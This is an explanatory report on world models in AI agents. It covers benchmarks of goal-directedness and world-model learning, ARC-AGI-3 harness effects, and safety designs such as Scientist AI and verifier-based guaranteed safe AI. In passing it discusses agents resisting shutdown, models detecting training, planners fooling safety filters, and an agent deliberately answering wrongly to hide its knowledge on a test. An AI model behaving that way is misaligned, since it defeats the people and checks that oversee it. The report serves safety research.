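In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes. A single measurement is typically off by a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements would typically be off by only 0.2 cm. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower 15 cm high on average, and the two tallest make one of about 17.5 cm. If a model could measure perfectly but its towers averaged 16.5 cm, it would gain 1.5 of the possible 2.5 cm over random choice, so its goal-directedness would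 be 0.6.

The researchers tested how well each model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size. They used similar methods for three other tasks. In the first, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the third, it had to do all of this and measure the blocks as well.

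Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Most models fell clearly short of full goal-directedness in at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have reached it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

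The score depends on the model knowing how to combine the smaller tasks. A model that doesn't know how will look unmotivated when its actual problem is poor planning. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though for some tasks the instructions had to point out that a first guess might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block 16 times. The score measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, not any other goals it may have from its training.

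*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes of its internal activity. The agent coped well with changes to its surroundings that didn't make the task harder, but goal-like cues unrelated to its task could affect what it did.

### Learning a world before knowing the task

All of these tests give the agent a goal from the start. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, wanted to test how well an agent learns a world model without one. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules, such as simulated plants that grow or sandcastles that a player can build. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, without any reward, and can reset it at any time. It then has to do one of three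 things:

- fill in the hidden part of a picture by choosing from six options
- notice when one of the world's rules changes
- bring part of the grid into a given arrangement

The agent knows which kind of test is coming but not the details, so it can't prepare for one particular goal.

People scored 90.2 per cent overall, OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5 per cent and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9 per cent. The researchers recruited 517 people and had 20 of them try each problem. They used the 80th-percentile score to represent someone making an effort, so the human figure is higher than an average participant would get. Each AI model had one try per problem. Scores in the arrangement task are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

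People and AI models explored differently. About an eighth of people's actions were resets, and afterwards people often repeated much of what they had done before, like an experimenter changing one thing at a time. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues think people use resets to test their ideas, but haven't shown that this causes people's higher scores.

Exploring more of a world wasn't enough for a high score. On average, o3 triggered 78 per cent of the rules while exploring, but it scored only 27.5 per cent on the test. Some models also noticed during the test that their observations contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still used the rule.

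The researchers also tested an agent that had the exact program for each world, and it still did worse than people on all three kinds of test. To find a changed rule, it ran the old and new versions of the world with the same random actions and looked for a difference, which fails if those actions never trigger the changed rule. To reach an arrangement, it searched no more than ten steps ahead. A low score on AutumnBench can therefore mean that an agent learned a poor model or that it used a good one badly.

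### What ARC-AGI-3 shows about memory

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the organisation behind Chollet's ARC puzzles, also has no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal while playing, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. An AI model plays through a *harness*, the software that manages its memory, tools and interaction with the task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

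The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which condenses a conversation that is getting too long. The table lists scores by how much the model was set to reason before acting.

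| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An earlier experiment helps explain why memory matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about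 a sixth as much text.

An agent playing a new game has to build its world model from what happens in the game. In POMDP notation, its policy maps the history hₜ to an action, and the harness determines how much of that history the policy receives. If the harness discards the rules the model has worked out, the model loses its knowledge of how the game behaves, but not its ability to learn such rules.

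These comparisons aren't clean *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. Preserved reasoning and compaction changed together in both cases, so their effects can't be separated using the published scores. Astra's two best-known scores also come from different reasoning settings, maximum for the Standard harness and high for the Provider Adapter. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness may lower their scores partly because it is unfamiliar. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, which could contain rules of the game, a plan or a guess about the goal. The higher score therefore doesn't show that a better world model was responsible.

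Astra also plays much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both use the same harness. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with the 99.9 per cent Astra scored using a different harness, as the technology site TNW explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with an official 30.16 per cent, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

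With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. It therefore explored these games efficiently, unlike the older models on AutumnBench. ARC-AGI-3 is easier in one respect, because its games contain no chance events, while 17 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds do.

ARC Prize also looked at the notes Astra wrote while playing, which included the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. Astra wrote them in a shorthand that it made up for each game. For example, one note recorded the turn number and the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

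In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. It built models, search programs and planners for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize doesn't report how well Astra would have done in PRO-LONG without these programs, so we don't know how much they contributed to its success. But programs like these may avoid the problem Qian's agents had. A search program can compare thousands of simulated moves and return the best one, so the language model doesn't have to interpret each prediction itself.

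## Can a world model be useful without a goal-seeking agent around it?

In PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own simulators to win games. A world model can also help people who make their own decisions. Kelvin's tide predictor had no goals, but a captain could use its output to decide when to sail.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very capable AI, called *Scientist AI*, that would explain and predict the world without pursuing any goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, worries that AI agents will deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so can help an agent achieve almost any goal. If nearly any goal can be combined with the same intelligence, as Bostrom argued, it is reasonable to ask whether a system could be intelligent without having a goal.

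### A theory generator and a question answerer

Scientist AI has two parts. The first generates theories that explain the available data, written as statements about causes and effects. Bengio and colleagues call this part the world model. It gives each theory a weight,

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

so short theories that fit the data get the most weight, much as in AIXI's predictor. The second part, the *inference machine*, takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true:

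P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

If X describes an action and Y a result, the two parts together do the job of a world model in this report's sense.

Suppose the parcel robot has asked for a key three times this week and been refused each time. Under one theory, half of all requests still succeed. Under another, the staff have stopped handing out keys. The first theory is two bits shorter, so it starts out four times as likely. But it gives three refusals a probability of only 1/8, while the second makes them certain. The weights are now 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 and 1, so the second theory is twice as likely as the first. Averaging the two theories' predictions gives the next request a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of success, whereas a system that kept only the likelier theory would put the chance at zero. Averaging matters most when the less likely theory predicts an accident.

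No computer can work through every theory, so neural networks would approximate both parts. The inference machine could learn largely from examples that the first part generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to learning Go from practice games generated with its rules. They expect answers to improve with more computing power, even without more data. But researchers have so far tried these training methods only on small, specialised problems, and the search for theories can miss a good one.

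### Why it might have no goals

According to Bengio and colleagues, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would have very little ability to affect the world because its only output is a probability.

Scientist AI's designers expect no goals to emerge, mainly because of how it is trained. A reinforcement-learning agent can increase its reward by changing the world, but Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, so training can reduce its errors only by changing the network. Each question also has a single correct answer, given the data and the starting weights, which leaves no room for a preference. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, which the system should refuse because any answer would count as correct. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which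 makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

Bengio and colleagues add that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely.

The first reason is the strongest, because it removes a known cause of unwanted goals. The argument that there is a single correct answer applies only to a perfectly trained system, and a real network will be slightly wrong about many things. The ten-bit argument is about theories, but the danger might lie in the network that approximates them. Bengio and colleagues accept that more research is needed on how agency might emerge.

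### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea (Time, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Its most detailed result so far is a safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

The new design handles text differently from a language model. Suppose a note on the gate reads "keys at the front desk". The training data would record that someone wrote this, and the system would separately estimate whether the keys are there. The system can then explain lies, boasts and threats without learning to produce them. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have.

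The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a safety filter in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. Suppose we sort all possible predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

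The argument that R is small relies on serious harm requiring many mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve a bad reply at 100 critical moments for each of them. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But the number would be very different if they weren't. A single flaw in the network, such as rating every warm-sounding reply as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the whole pattern would then be about as likely as that flaw. Nobody can calculate R or C for a real system. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find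 any wouldn't prove the claim.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but its theorem is too narrow to establish this. The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, and leaves out unintended errors, deliberate misuse and agents that people build on top of it. The predictor's performance depends on further assumptions, and a filter that withholds risky answers will sometimes withhold useful ones.

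This is still mostly a design. The 2026 paper lists what the method for rewriting text must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it will use to train and evaluate the main components. LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers disturbed a model's internal activity on one sentence, the model could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance is common in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might learn to detect when it is being trained.

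### Guaranteed safe AI

A second proposal keeps the agent but uses a separate world model to check what it proposes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes this approach. An AI system of any kind proposes a plan or a controller. A world model predicts the effects of that plan or controller, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* tries to prove that the predictions meet the specification. If the proof fails, the plan or controller isn't used.

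Suppose the parcel robot's specification allows at most 3 per cent of parcels to go undelivered. Using the original table, the verifier calculates the losses as

short: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

long: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

and approves only the long corridor. It doesn't need to know what the planner wants. But if the staff have stopped handing out keys, the long corridor really loses 5 per cent of parcels. The proof remains valid for the table and is wrong about the building. The specification can also leave things out. Nothing in this one stops the robot from knocking someone over, and the table has no people in it.

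Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the world model. They want models that represent their own uncertainty and that human experts can inspect. But the most useful AI systems would work in hospitals, companies and cities, and nobody has a model of these settings that is usable in a proof.

Demonstrations so far are much smaller. In 2024, Thom Badings and colleagues trained a second neural network to certify that a controller would probably reach its target without entering a forbidden region. They tested this on simulated systems with a few variables and known equations of motion. The same year, Bengio and others tested filters based on weighted theories in a simulated gambling game where a bad choice could cause an explosion. Their cautious filter evaluates an action using a plausible but pessimistic theory instead of the average across theories. Britain's Advanced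 Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, originally directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

### A loop that makes a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can make it part of an agent by adding a few lines of code:

next action = arg max_a P(goal | history, a)

The code lists some actions, uses Scientist AI to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, and carries out the best one. It then adds the result to the history and repeats the process. This is model-predictive control with Scientist AI as the world model. The user sets the goal, and the history serves as the memory that the predictor lacks.

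Bengio and colleagues recognised this in 2025 and noted that someone could do it by accident. The objection is about the predictor's users, because its answers can all be honest and still help someone plan an attack.

Their reply is to have another copy of Scientist AI act as a filter. In the 2026 version, the filter withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. (The odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm. Going from a 0.1 to a 0.2 per cent chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 0.7.)

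Small risks can still add up. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulate, the chance of harm rises from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent, even though no single answer looks dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the whole series of answers.

A planner that searches for plans the filter will approve is a harder problem, because it will tend to find plans whose danger the filter underestimates, just as the robot with 10,000 corridors picked one that its model overrated. The 2025 proposal requires a filter at least as capable as the system it checks, and suggests using extra computation on suspicious cases. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover questions designed to fool the predictor. A user who controls the software can remove the filter, so Bengio and colleagues say that laws and treaties are also needed.

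### Why people build agents anyway

In the early 2010s, some writers on AI safety hoped that developers would stick to *tool AI*, software that provides information and leaves decisions to people. Gwern Branwen argued against this in his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". One of his arguments was that having a person read each forecast and act on it adds expense and delay, so a company that lets software act directly will beat one that doesn't. In fast stock trading, for example, a human decision would come far too late.

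The other argument is that a system predicts better if it can choose which calculation to run next, which examples to study or which measurements to make. MuZero's search works well because it chooses which branches to explore.

The economic argument is about developers and their customers, and events so far support it. Time described OpenAI and Google as investing heavily in agents. Bengio answers that people can have most of the benefits of AI without agents. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, for example, have helped biologists without taking any actions. But developers still have a reason to attach a useful predictor to something that acts. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only way to avoid this. They hope that a safer source of the same benefits would make an agreement easier to reach.

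Gwern's argument about prediction applies to the predictor itself, and Scientist AI's designers partly accept it. Their system would choose which explanations to consider before answering a hard question. The designers allow this as long as training rewards the choices only for improving predictions on fixed data. We won't know whether this restriction makes the system much less capable until a large one has been trained.

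### Predictions that change what they predict

An honest forecast can change the outcome even if nobody misuses it. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if customers stay calm and a 90 per cent chance if they panic. Customers panic whenever a trusted forecast puts the risk at 50 per cent or more. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 90 per cent would then both be accurate, so a predictor that selects forecasts only for accuracy would not favour the one that avoids a panic.

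Sometimes no forecast can be right, because people react to it. Suppose a bridge has an 80 per cent chance of a traffic jam, but drivers avoid it if the forecast is 50 per cent or more, which cuts the chance to 20 per cent. Any forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, and any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the predictor's influence from the question, but it would answer 80 per cent for the bridge, which is badly wrong for drivers who read it. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were published, and separate code chooses which to publish. The code follows rules such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast is exactly right, it publishes one that is nearly right. Whoever writes the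 rules still influences the bank's future, but other people can inspect those rules.

The 2026 paper also examines whether consequence-invariance would stop a predictor from using such influence for itself. In its example, a number z starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as that lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so the predictor could steer the number by choosing its forecasts. Let b(z) be the forecast for "up" minus one half. If the predictor's data and starting assumptions treat up and down alike, consequence-invariance requires

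b(−z) = −b(z)

Setting z = 0 gives b(0) = 0, so the predictor can't push the number up from its starting point. Steering the number to 5 from everywhere would break the rule, but steering it to 0 wouldn't, because pushing down from above and up from below is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require this symmetry only of the training method, since a partly trained predictor will usually make some lopsided errors.

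### Who chooses the experiments?

Watching the world may not be enough to learn how it works, as in the examples of the recorded drivers and Feldbaum's dual control. Bengio and colleagues answer that Scientist AI can propose experiments for people to carry out, and would favour those that most reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. In the key example, the theories have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. One more request for a key would cut this to 0.60 bits on average. Asking the staff whether they have changed the policy is the better experiment, because it would cut the uncertainty to zero if they answer truthfully.

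A component that chooses experiments for the information they would provide has a goal, even if a narrow one. It might favour experiments that are dangerous or that interfere with how it receives the results. The proposed safeguards are to filter out harmful experiments and exclude any that involve the AI's own workings. Human scientists then decide what to do. This is slower than letting the system run the laboratory, so the economic pressure that Gwern described also applies here.

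The results also create a slow feedback loop from one version of the predictor to the next. The 2026 design allows new observations to go into the next predictor's training data, but it forbids choosing between versions by how well things turned out after people used them. A company that keeps the version its customers like best would be making this kind of choice, even if its training code never refers to customers.

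### Checking an agent with its own model

Guaranteed safe AI needs a world model, but agents may learn to act in environments that people can't yet model. Richens and colleagues suggest getting the model from the agent itself. Their method estimates a transition function from a general agent's choices alone, so it would work even if a company kept its system's internals secret. A verifier could then use the recovered model to check the agent's plans.

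The theorem covers only finite worlds with fixed probabilities. Even among these, large worlds are a problem because the procedure tests one transition at a time. The published test used a world with 20 states, whereas a building that takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰.

Rare events, which include most serious accidents, are another problem. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001, and a safety engineer wants to estimate it to within 10% of its value. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that accuracy only if the agent can handle goals with about 222,000 steps.

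Richens and colleagues note that a recovered transition function also doesn't show how variables affect each other within a single moment. If a warning light and a gate's lock always change together, an engineer can't use the model to work out whether disabling the light would open the gate.

The most serious obstacle is that the agent has to try to do well. The proof infers the agent's beliefs from its bets, assuming that it bets well. An agent that recognised the test and wanted to hide what it knew could deliberately press the wrong button. The recovered model would then be wrong, but this would not contradict the theorem, which covers only agents that meet its standard of competence. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what an agent knows.

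Even if an agent is honest, a model recovered from its choices is more useful for checking what the agent believed than whether those beliefs are true. If the parcel robot wrongly believes that half of all requests for a key succeed, the recovered model will contain the same mistake, and the robot's bad plan will pass a check against it. Finding the mistake requires a model from another source. But Richens and colleagues show that if an agent chooses well given its beliefs, the procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An engineer could use them to check whether the agent expected its plan to cause harm.
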